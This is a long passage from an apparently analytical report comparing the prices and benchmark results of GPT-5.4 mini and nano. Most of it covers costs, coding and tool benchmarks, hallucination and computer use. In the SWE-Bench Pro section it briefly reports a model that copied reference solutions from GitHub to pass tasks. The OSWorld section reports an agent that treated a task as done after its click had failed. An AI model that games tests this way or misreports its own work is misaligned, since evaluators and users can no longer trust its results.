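| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 | $2.00 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 | $0.40 | $0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 | $1.50 | – |

GPT-5.4 mini cost 3 times as much as GPT-5 mini for input and 2.25 times as much for output, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano, faster and more capable*. GPT-5.4 nano cost 4 times as much as GPT-5 nano for input and 3.125 times as much for output. Even so, GPT-5.4 nano was slightly cheaper than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google's cheapest model in the table, and GPT-5.4 mini was priced between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

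Some customers pay more than these prices. OpenAI adds 10% for mini and nano when a customer needs data processed in a particular region, and it charges separately for some tools, such as web search. GPT-5.4 has a higher rate for very long prompts, and Tiberium listed that rate as $5 for input and $22.50 for output.

### The cost of a job

The cost of a job in dollars, leaving out tool fees and surcharges, is:

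cost = (uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

Suppose an online shop has a model summarise 10,000 customer messages. Each request contains 1,000 input tokens, including the shop's instructions, and each summary is 200 tokens long. The job uses 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens. On nano, the input costs $2.00 and the output $2.50, for a total of $4.50.

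The second column of the table below gives the cost of the same job if the model also writes 1,000 reasoning tokens for each message, about as many as in the sample response in OpenAI's reasoning guide. This raises the output from 2 million to 12 million tokens.

| Model | Without reasoning | With 1,000 reasoning tokens per message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $1.30 | $5.30 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $4.50 | $17.00 |
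| GPT-5 mini | $6.50 | $26.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $16.50 | $61.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | $55.00 | $205.00 |

With this much reasoning, mini costs more than GPT-5.4 does without any. The two cost the same when mini writes about 860 reasoning tokens per message. This fits cbg0's reading of OpenAI's launch chart, in which mini at high effort cost about as much as GPT-5.4 at low effort on coding tasks. If mini needs a lot of reasoning to get a job right, a developer should also price GPT-5.4 with little or no reasoning.

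The amount of reasoning can vary far more than in this example. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the full-size GPT-5 used 23 times as many tokens at high effort as at minimal effort on the same tests. If nano's output grew by that factor, from 200 tokens per message to 4,600, the shop's job would cost $59.50, which is also more than GPT-5.4 would cost without reasoning. The real increase would probably be smaller, because summarising messages is easier than those tests.

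The default settings can also hide the price rise, because GPT-5 mini reasons by default and GPT-5.4 mini does not. If the shop had never set a reasoning effort, and GPT-5 mini had been writing 1,000 reasoning tokens per message, switching to GPT-5.4 mini would have cut its bill from $26.50 to $16.50. The summaries might also have become worse without the reasoning.

Caching helps most when requests begin with the same long text. Suppose the shop puts a 4,000-token list of its policies before each 1,000-token message. On mini, the resulting 50 million input tokens would cost $37.50 at full price. If OpenAI could reuse the list for nearly every message, the input would cost $10.50, and the cost of the whole job would fall from $46.50 to $19.50.

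### Images

Nano's description of Willison's museum photograph cost 0.069 cents, about four-fifths of it for the input. Willison calculated that, at that rate, nano could describe all 76,000 pictures in his collection for about $52. Mini would cost about $195 for the same number of tokens.

OpenAI divides a picture into small squares, called patches, and multiplies their number by a factor that depends on the model to get the number of tokens it bills. A developer on OpenAI's forum worked out the details in March by sending the same pictures to several models and comparing the token counts that came back. For a picture of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, which is 50 patches wide and 50 high, the counts and the resulting costs were:

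| Model | Input tokens billed | Cost of 1,000 such pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3,008 | $2.26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1,833 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3,008 | $0.60 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2,289 | $0.11 |

For large pictures, the new models cost about five times as much as the old ones, a bigger increase than the increase in list prices. The new models processed all 2,500 patches of the picture, while OpenAI first shrank it to 1,521 patches for the old ones. The extra detail helps with reading small print on a receipt, but probably not with deciding whether a photo shows a cat.

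Customers who don't need the detail can shrink pictures before sending them. The developer found that shrunken pictures cost 3 times as much on GPT-5.4 mini as on its predecessor, and 3.2 times as much on GPT-5.4 nano as on GPT-5 nano. Nano's increase is smaller than the fourfold rise in its input price because each patch now counts as 1.2 tokens, down from 1.5. Willison's 76,000 descriptions would have cost about $12 on GPT-5 nano, if they were the same length and the model did no reasoning.

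The developer also found that OpenAI's documentation gave the wrong factors and size limits, and that the same picture used about 6% fewer tokens through Chat Completions than through the Responses API. OpenAI may have changed both since March. Anyone planning to process millions of pictures can measure token use by sending a few typical ones and reading the counts in the responses.

### Costs in independent tests

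Artificial Analysis calculates that nano at xhigh effort costs an average of $0.15 per task in its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of abilities such as answering science questions, writing code and working through long documents. For each test, Artificial Analysis divides the total cost of the input, cached text, reasoning and answers by the number of tasks. It then averages the results, giving each test the same weight as in the index.

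The shop's messages cost 0.045 cents each on nano without reasoning. An average task in the index costs more than 300 times as much, at the same price per token. Some index tasks require many steps with tools, and each step can send earlier text back to the model as input.

The extra reasoning does raise nano's score on the index, from 18 without reasoning to 31 at medium effort and 40 at xhigh. In the Hacker News thread, the user renewiltord similarly warned that GPT-5.4's default effort of none gave "very low intelligence". It is therefore hard to get both nano's low price and its best scores. The shop's 10,000 summaries cost $4.50 only if nano runs without reasoning, where its index score is less than half its score at xhigh.

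Each model's total token use in these tests is known only second-hand. Salis reported in AIgazine shortly after the launch that mini had produced over 235 million output tokens in Artificial Analysis' tests and nano over 210 million, both well above competing models. If those figures are right, mini's output would cost about $1,060 at launch prices, four times as much as nano's $260. Mini scored 48 and nano 44 in those tests, which used an earlier version of the index.

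Salis also reported that nano offered more intelligence for the money than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, despite using more tokens. Nano's price per token was low enough to make up for the extra tokens.

### The allowance in Codex

OpenAI said that mini used 30% of the GPT-5.4 quota in Codex, so developers could do simpler coding tasks for "about one-third the cost". Mini's API prices are also 30% of GPT-5.4's. A subscriber whose allowance covered 100 tasks on GPT-5.4 could do about 330 similar tasks on mini, if mini needed no more tokens or attempts per task.

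One heavy Codex user, beklein, called this the highlight of the release. Another user, nicpottier, had been looking for a model to run a personal AI agent and found that mini, on a $20 plan, was the first that was both decent and cheap enough. Others were less pleased about having to choose the model themselves. The user hyperbovine said that judging each request's difficulty and switching models by hand was "a bit of a deal breaker", although another user pointed out that saved profiles could do some of this.

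The discount ended when OpenAI withdrew both models from Codex for subscribers at the end of August.

### The dispute over the price rise

The Decoder called the increase a "steep price hike" and thought OpenAI would probably justify it by citing the new models' better performance. In the Hacker News thread, HugoDias noted that nano beat GPT-5 mini on most of OpenAI's benchmarks but complained that models were getting more expensive. Another user, simianwords, replied that models were getting cheaper for a given level of performance.

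The best evidence for that reply is a comparison of GPT-5.4 nano with GPT-5 mini. Nano costs 20% less for input and 37.5% less for output, and it scores higher on every test of coding, tool use and science knowledge in OpenAI's launch tables. A company using GPT-5 mini for such work could move down a size to nano and pay $4.50 instead of $6.50 for a job like the shop's. The argument does not hold for every job, because nano scored lower than GPT-5 mini on computer use and image tests. OpenAI also did not say how many tokens each model used to get its scores.

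Nano might also have suited the developer in *Clarification needed* who wanted to keep classifying text at about GPT-5 mini's price, but only until nano shuts down in April 2027.

Customers of GPT-5 nano had no cheaper size to move to. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano for most new work where speed and cost matter, even on its reference page for the older model, *GPT-5 nano*, although the newer model costs three to four times as much. For these customers, upgrading is worth the money only if GPT-5 nano makes mistakes that matter.

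Google's small models were also getting more expensive. A user called philipkglass, who had to label millions of images by whether they were sexually suggestive, said that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite did this well. Google was going to retire that model in June, and philipkglass found that its successor cost more without being noticeably better. Another user, pzo, noted that the price had risen again with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

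A small improvement can still be worth a higher price if mistakes are expensive. The user powera wrote that GPT-5 mini was good enough for many simple tasks 99% of the time. If GPT-5 mini got 100 of the shop's 10,000 summaries wrong and GPT-5.4 mini got none wrong, the shop would pay an extra $10, or 10 cents for each mistake avoided. That would be worth it if an employee would otherwise have to correct the mistakes, but not if nobody would notice them.

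Powera also asked whether OpenAI had sold the old models at a loss or whether the new ones were much larger. Another user claimed that the new models were larger, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes or its own costs, so the reason for the price rise is unknown.

### Cheaper successors

OpenAI's prices for small models have since fallen. On 22 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs*). That is half of GPT-5.4 nano's input price and 40% of its output price. OpenAI attributed the lower prices to improvements in caching and in how it runs the models, and told Franzen that they were permanent.

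In Codex, the current model nearest to mini is GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, 73% less than mini for both. Luna must have cost about $1.00 and $6.00, more than mini, before OpenAI cut its price by 80% on 30 July. In the API, the nearest current model is GPT-6.1 Terra, which still has a higher list price than mini.

The table applies Franzen's September prices to the shop's 10,000 messages, again without reasoning. The prices for mini and nano are their launch prices, which OpenAI's reference pages still listed in July.

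| Model | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.60 | $2.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $4.40 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | $1.25 | $4.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until the end of 2026 | $0.75 | $3.75 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $4.50 | $16.50 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $40.00 |

GPT-5 nano, at $1.30, is still the cheapest for the job of the small models OpenAI has offered since August 2025, but OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December. Its users will pay about 50% more for the same job on GPT-6 Luna. Moving to GPT-5.4 nano in March would have raised their costs much more.

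A nano customer who switches to GPT-6 Luna and keeps the default effort can still pay more. If Luna writes 500 reasoning tokens for each of the shop's messages, it costs $4.50, the same as nano without reasoning. At 1,000 reasoning tokens per message, Luna costs $7.00.

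## Results in coding, tool use and reasoning

OpenAI's launch tables contain eight results for coding, tool use and reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini and nano both beat GPT-5 mini on all eight. OpenAI said that GPT-5.4 mini approaches GPT-5.4 on several tests. It trailed the larger model by 3 to 15 points, with the smallest gap on SWE-Bench Pro and the largest on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | GPT-5 mini |
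|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changing real software | 57.7% | 54.4% | 52.4% | 45.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working at a command line | 75.1% | 60.0% | 46.3% | 38.2% |
| MCP Atlas | Finding answers with tools | 67.2% | 57.7% | 56.1% | 47.6% |
| Toolathlon | Longer jobs in several programs | 54.6% | 42.9% | 35.5% | 26.9% |
| τ2-bench telecom | Phone support | 98.9% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 74.1% |
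| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions | 52.1% | 41.5% | 37.7% | 31.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions | 39.8% | 28.2% | 24.3% | 18.3% |

### SWE-Bench Pro

In SWE-Bench Pro, as in SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix or extend a real software project. It gets a bug report or feature request, along with a list of requirements, and produces a patch, a set of changes to the code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from the projects' histories, so each has a solution the developers wrote at the time. Those solutions change an average of 107 lines in four files. OpenAI used the public part of the benchmark, which has 731 tasks from 11 projects.

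A patch has to pass two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and must pass on the new code, which shows that the patch solves the problem. The second set already passes and must keep passing, so a patch that fixes a website's shopping cart but breaks its login page gets no credit.

Mini scored 3.3 points lower than GPT-5.4, solving about 24 fewer of the 731 tasks. With that many tasks, a score near 55% has a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, so much of the difference could be due to chance. Nano scored only 2 points lower than mini, at little more than a quarter of the price per token.

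Scores also depend heavily on how the tester runs the model. Deng and colleagues measured 41.8% for the full-size GPT-5 at high effort, with at most 50 turns per task. OpenAI reported a higher score, 45.7%, for GPT-5 mini, but the smaller model is unlikely to be better. Comparisons within one tester's table are more reliable than comparisons between tables.

About 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published after the launch. Some tests require details that the task description omits, and others check so little that an incomplete patch can pass. The Decoder gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description asked for one space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

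The broken tasks may make mini look closer to GPT-5.4 than it is. If both models failed all of the broken tasks, which make up 30% of the total, mini would have solved about 78% of the rest and GPT-5.4 about 82%, a gap of 4.7 points instead of 3.3. This estimate is rough because models do pass some of the broken tasks.

Models can also cheat on this test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the testers blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. OpenAI did not say in its launch announcement whether its models had internet access during the test.

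Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, which left 642. They did not test the GPT-5.4 models on the new set, but the models they tested solved between 87% and 99% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's recommended successors to its older mini models, solved 92.4%.

### Terminal-Bench 2.0

Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete at a command line, where programmers control a computer by typing instructions. The paper *Terminal-Bench* describes version 2.0 as 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a human-written solution and tests. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives the example of training a text classifier on Yelp reviews. The classifier must be smaller than 150 megabytes and get at least 62% of a hidden set of reviews right. In Vals AI's scoring, a model must pass all of a task's tests to get any credit.

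Mini solved 60.0% of the 89 tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 75.1%, a difference of about 13 tasks. The smaller models fell further behind here than on SWE-Bench Pro, possibly because these tasks often take many steps and an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

This benchmark also had faults, and in May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and others gave the model too little computing capacity to finish. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different query language.

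Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that the corrections raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but hardly changed their order. OpenAI's figures for version 2.0 may therefore be too low, but the ranking of its models is probably right.

Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran the corrected version and got 54.7% for mini and 41.6% for nano. Both scores are about 5 points below OpenAI's, even though the corrections tend to raise scores. One likely reason is the harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the computer and sends back the results. Vals AI tested mini and nano with a harness called Terminus 2. On its list, the later GPT-5.5 scored 76.4% with Terminus 2 and 57.3% with another harness, Codex.

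Vals AI did not list GPT-5.4, so its results can't show how close mini comes to that model. Mini scored slightly above Gemini 3 Flash (53.9%) and well above Claude Haiku 4.5 (43.8%). Newer small models have overtaken it. GPT-6 Luna solved 73.0% of the tasks at about 3 cents each, compared with 29 cents for mini. The best model on the list, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 87.6%.

### Tool use

MCP Atlas gives a model a question in ordinary language and access to real outside services through MCP. The model has to choose the right tools, call them in a sensible order and write an answer. The score depends on whether the answer contains the expected facts.

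Toolathlon tests models on longer jobs that involve several programs, such as a spreadsheet and an email account. A script checks whether the model left the programs in the right state, so a model fails if it reports emailing a file that it never sent.

Nano was 1.6 points behind mini on MCP Atlas but 7.4 points behind on Toolathlon. A developer who needs a model to look something up with a few tool calls could reasonably try nano first. For longer jobs, mini's higher price is easier to justify.

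In τ2-bench telecom, the model plays a support agent for a phone company, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent can look up the account, but only the customer can do things like restart the phone or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to give clear instructions. It must also follow the company's rules. The model gets credit if the problem is solved by the end of the conversation.

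All three GPT-5.4 models solved more than 92% of these cases, while GPT-5 mini solved 74.1%. This is nano's largest improvement over GPT-5 mini in the eight results, but it depends heavily on reasoning effort.

### Science and expert questions

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. A model's score is the share it answers correctly. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, experts with doctorates get 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access.

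GPT-5 mini scored 81.6%, already far above the experts. GPT-5.4 nano scored 82.8%, a gain of two or three correct answers, which is too few to show a real improvement. GPT-5.4 mini scored 88.0%, about ten questions short of GPT-5.4.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-checked questions in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The model gives a short answer or chooses an option, and its score is again the share it gets right. OpenAI ran the test with and without tools. Its tables don't list the tools, but the tools in such tests usually include web search and code execution.

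Tools raised each model's score by 12 or 13 points. Mini scored 41.5% with tools, slightly higher than GPT-5.4's 39.8% without them. If a question depends on facts a model can look up, giving mini a search tool may therefore help as much as switching to GPT-5.4.

### How much of the gap mini closes

To test the word "approaches", one can calculate how far mini has moved from its predecessor towards the larger model:

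share of gap closed = (mini − GPT-5 mini) ÷ (GPT-5.4 − GPT-5 mini)

A result of 0% means that GPT-5.4 mini is no better than GPT-5 mini, and 100% means that it equals GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 mini scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5 mini, closing about 73% of the 12.0-point gap to GPT-5.4. The table also gives this percentage for nano.

| Test | Gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, in points | Share mini closes | Share nano closes | Points mini still lacks |
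|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ2-bench telecom | 24.8 | 78% | 74% | 5.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.0 | 73% | 56% | 3.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 36.9 | 59% | 22% | 15.1 |
| Toolathlon | 27.7 | 58% | 31% | 11.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 11.4 | 56% | 11% | 5.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 19.6 | 52% | 43% | 9.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 20.5 | 48% | 30% | 10.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 21.5 | 46% | 28% | 11.6 |

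GPT-5.4 mini can fairly be said to approach GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro and τ2-bench. On the other tests, it scores roughly halfway between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4. That is still good for a model that costs 30% as much as GPT-5.4, but it would disappoint a customer who expected nearly the same performance.

The share of the gap closed does not show how large the gap is. GPT-5.4 mini closes almost the same share of the gap to GPT-5.4 on GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, but it remains 5 points behind on GPQA Diamond and 15 points behind on Terminal-Bench.

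The 78% figure also doesn't show how often the models fail. Mini did best on τ2-bench, but even there it failed 6.6% of the cases, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.4. At those rates, a phone company with 10,000 such calls a month would have about 660 left unsolved with mini and about 110 with GPT-5.4. The company might care more about the 550 extra unsolved calls than about the 78%.

When the gap is small, a little random variation in the score greatly changes the share mini closes. On SWE-Bench Pro, mini would have closed 56% of the gap if it had scored 2 points lower, and 89% if it had scored 2 points higher.

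GPT-5 mini's results are at high, its maximum reasoning effort, while the newer models' are at xhigh. This comparison is fair for customers who want the best each model can do, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better model and how much from longer reasoning. If GPT-5 mini had an xhigh setting that raised its SWE-Bench Pro score by 3 points, GPT-5.4 mini would close 63% of the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, rather than 73%.

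### The effect of reasoning effort

OpenAI's tables give no scores for mini or nano at "none", their default reasoning setting. Scores at that setting are probably much lower than the published ones, since nano scored 18 without reasoning and 40 at xhigh on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis' index.

LLMBase, a website that republishes Artificial Analysis' results, lists nano's scores without reasoning on three of the tests in OpenAI's tables. The other two columns show OpenAI's own figures.

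| Test | Nano, no reasoning | Nano, xhigh | GPT-5 mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ2-bench telecom | 34.8% | 92.5% | 74.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.8% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 4.2% | 24.3% | 18.3% |

Some of the difference could come from the testers' methods. LLMBase's *GPT-5.4 (xhigh)* gives Artificial Analysis' scores for GPT-5.4 at the same effort that OpenAI used. The two testers were within 2 points of each other on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, so nano's much lower scores there are almost certainly due to the lack of reasoning. On τ2-bench, Artificial Analysis got 87.1% for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI got 98.9%. That 12-point gap is large, but much smaller than nano's 58-point drop.

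A customer who switches from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5.4 nano because of the launch tables, but keeps the default reasoning effort, could therefore get much worse results. Sorting messages into complaints and orders may work well without reasoning, but a support agent like the one in τ2-bench probably needs reasoning.

Mini is also slow at high effort. Vals AI ran it at xhigh on the Vals Index, its own collection of tests, and reported an average of about 17 minutes and 63 cents per test.

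### Artificial Analysis' index and the missing GPT-5 nano

Artificial Analysis' launch results, as Salis reported them, include GPT-5 nano, which is missing from OpenAI's tables:

| Model | Intelligence Index at launch |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 41 |
| GPT-5 nano | 27 |

Salis did not name the version of the index. It was probably 4.0, because the report mentions IFBench, an instruction-following test that was part of version 4.0 but not of 4.1.1. This would also explain why nano scored 44 at launch and scores 40 on version 4.1.1.

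Nano gained 17 points on its predecessor while mini gained only 7, so OpenAI was right to call nano a significant upgrade, at least at high effort. LLMBase reports that nano scored 24.4 without reasoning, probably also on version 4.0. That is below GPT-5 nano's 27, which Artificial Analysis presumably measured with reasoning on.

Design for Online's *OpenAI: GPT-5.4 Mini* republished Artificial Analysis' results for mini on individual tests. Comparing these results with LLMBase's figures for GPT-5.4 provides an independent check of how close the two models are.

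| Test | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ2-bench telecom | 87.1% | 83.3% | 3.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 92.0% | 87.5% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 57.6% | 52.3% | 5.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.6% | 26.6% | 15.0 |

As in OpenAI's tables, mini is close to GPT-5.4 in phone support and science questions and far behind on Humanity's Last Exam. But it may be less weak at command-line work than OpenAI's table suggests. It was 5.3 points behind GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench Hard, which uses a different set of tasks, compared with 15.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

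Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1 of the index, which uses mostly different tests, so scores on that version cannot be compared with the 48 and 44 from March.

### A test with database questions

CVS Health measured accuracy as well as speed in its database test, which is closer to everyday office work than most of these benchmarks. The model answers questions from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. An answer is correct if the query returns the same data as a reference query.

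CVS Health found that mini answered 53.2% of questions correctly, 1.6 points less than GPT-5.4, while nano answered 40.0% correctly. Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7.4 points higher than mini. Mini answered 70.3% of the simple questions correctly, but 37.3% of the most difficult ones.

CVS Health's results page doesn't give the reasoning effort, but mini's average of 3.6 seconds per question suggests little or no reasoning. If so, these results are the best available evidence for developers who keep the default setting, and they favour mini. Mini was almost as accurate as GPT-5.4 and much faster. Nano was cheaper but no faster, and it made many more mistakes.

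A customer quoted in OpenAI's announcement said that mini had higher pass rates than GPT-5.4 in the customer's own tests. This is much weaker evidence, because the quotation includes no figures and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

### Made-up answers

Language models sometimes present false information as fact, which researchers call hallucination. Artificial Analysis tests for this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A model's score, which can range from −100 to 100, rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones, and doesn't change when the model declines to answer.

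Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partly right + declined)

GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of 89%, according to AIgazine. The hallucination rate covers only the questions it didn't get right, and on nearly all of those it gave a false answer instead of saying it didn't know. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 50 right and 44 or 45 wrong, and the other 5 or 6 would be partly right or unanswered.

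Salis reported that mini and nano both hallucinated more than some competitors in the launch tests, probably those for version 4.0 of the index, because they tended to answer when they should have declined. The report gives no hallucination rate for either model, so it is unclear whether they hallucinate more or less than GPT-5.4.

Mini does much better when it is given the facts. The software company Vectara tests how often models invent facts while summarising a document. In May 2026, mini did so in 5.5% of its summaries, compared with 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Mini's rate was the lowest among eleven models compared on the blog of CodingFleet, a company that offers access to AI models. The comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 or nano.

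These results suggest that a company using mini to answer customers' questions about its products should supply the product manual with each question. Without the manual, mini is likely to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Even with the manual, it may invent facts, as it did in about one summary in eighteen in Vectara's test, so someone should still check answers where a mistake would be serious.

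## Results with images, computer screens and long texts

GPT-5.4 mini comes very close to GPT-5.4 at operating a computer through screenshots, at least in OpenAI's own tests, but falls far behind it on very long texts. Nano scores below the older GPT-5 mini in all four of OpenAI's results for screens, pictures and documents.

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
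| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 75.0% | 72.1% | 39.0% | 42.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions about pictures | 81.2% | 76.6% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| MMMU-Pro, with Python | The same, with code to help | 81.5% | 78.0% | 69.5% | 74.1% |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 (lower is better) | Turning document pages into text | 0.109 | 0.1263 | 0.2419 | 0.1791 |

### How a model operates a computer

A model cannot move a mouse itself. It tells the developer's program what to do, and the program does it. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a loop that works like this:

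1. The program sends the model a task, such as changing the delivery address on an order.
2. The model usually asks for a screenshot, and the program sends one.
3. The model returns one or more actions, such as a click on the address box followed by some typing.
4. The program carries out the actions in order and sends a new screenshot.
5. The model chooses its next actions from the new screenshot, and the loop repeats until it returns no more.

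Besides clicking and typing, the model can scroll, drag, press key combinations and wait for a page to load. It gives the position of each click as coordinates, so if it is off by a few pixels, it can click the wrong button. OpenAI therefore recommends sending screenshots at full resolution. Developers who find this too expensive can shrink the screenshots, but their program then has to scale the model's coordinates to match the original screen.

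OpenAI also advises developers to run the loop in an isolated browser or virtual machine, and to have the program ask the user before it deletes data, sends a message or makes a payment.

### OSWorld-Verified

OSWorld tests a model on tasks in ordinary desktop programs, such as a web browser or a word processor. Each task has a prepared starting state and a script that checks the result, according to *OSWorld*, the paper that introduced the test. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document.

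The Verified version dates from July 2025. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how the test's makers dealt with about 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, and some scripts rejected correct answers. In the line-spacing task, for example, the script should accept a correct answer whether or not the model also changes the empty line between the paragraphs.

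Mini scored 2.9 points lower than GPT-5.4. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) counts 361 tasks, so the difference is about ten tasks and could easily be due to chance. Mini closed 91% of the gap between GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4, its best result in the launch tables. Nano scored 3 points lower than GPT-5 mini, which could also be due to chance, but it clearly did not improve on the older model.

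People solved about 72.4% of the tasks, so mini matched them and GPT-5.4 did slightly better. The comparison is loose because the human figure comes from the original study, before the repairs. The best model in that study solved 12.24%.

Scores on this test also depend on the set-up. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and later 74.0% with a setting that kept screenshots at their original resolution. Some of mini's 30-point lead over GPT-5 mini may therefore come from sharper images. In XLANG Lab's tests, OpenAI's older o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it could take.

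Nano's score has little practical use because OpenAI does not offer its computer use tool with nano. A developer could connect nano to a screenshot program through function calling, but nano would probably fail more often than it succeeded.

By July 2026 other models had outscored both GPT-5.4 and mini. Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5%, and only Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher among the models in its report. XLANG Lab had released a harder test, OSWorld 2.0, on 26 June. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says it has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

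### Why small errors add up

A model that nearly always chooses the right action can still fail many tasks, because each task takes many actions. If every action has the same chance of being right, and one wrong action ruins the task, then:

chance of finishing = (chance that one action is right)^(number of actions)

| Chance that one action is right | 10 actions | 20 actions | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
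| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |

As an illustration, if every OSWorld task took 20 actions, mini's 72.1% would correspond to getting 98.4% of actions right, and nano's 39.0% to 95.4%. Nobody measured these per-action rates, but a difference of 3 points per action would be enough to produce the 33-point gap between the two models.

Real agents can recover from some mistakes, for instance by closing a menu they opened by accident. They can also make things worse by carrying on as if a failed action had worked. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to play an online video. It opened the right window and entered the address, but its click missed the Play button and it then treated the task as finished.

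### A much lower score in an outside test

Choi and colleagues ran mini on 316 OSWorld tasks and got a success rate of 18.3%, about a quarter of OpenAI's figure. Mini completed one of 50 sampled tasks (2.0%) from WebForge, a test of browser use.

A simple agent gave mini the current screenshot and up to three earlier ones with the actions taken, and stopped after 50 steps. Mini's OSWorld score rose to 27.2% when the agent also had a memory of successful actions from other tasks and examples of how to recover from mistakes.

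An AI model also sorted the failures by cause and could assign more than one cause to each task. Mini missed its target when clicking in 27.5% of all tasks. In 67.1%, it failed to find or carry out an operation that was not visible on the screen, such as a command inside a menu. For example, when asked to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide, the agent looked in the top menu, but the setting was behind a tab at the side.

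It is hard to say how much of the difference from 72.1% comes from the agent, the selection of tasks or the reasoning effort, which was xhigh in OpenAI's test. A developer who runs mini in a simple loop can't count on a score close to the published one.

### Pictures and documents

MMMU-Pro consists of questions about images such as charts, diagrams and maps. It is a harder version of MMMU, a test whose answers models could often guess without the picture, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. Mini scored 4.6 points lower than GPT-5.4 on MMMU-Pro.

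With Python, a model can write code to enlarge part of a picture or do a calculation. Using Python raised GPT-5 mini's score by 6.6 points, GPT-5.4 nano's by 3.4, GPT-5.4 mini's by 1.4 and GPT-5.4's by 0.3. As a result, GPT-5.4 nano's gap behind GPT-5 mini grew from 1.4 to 4.6 points.

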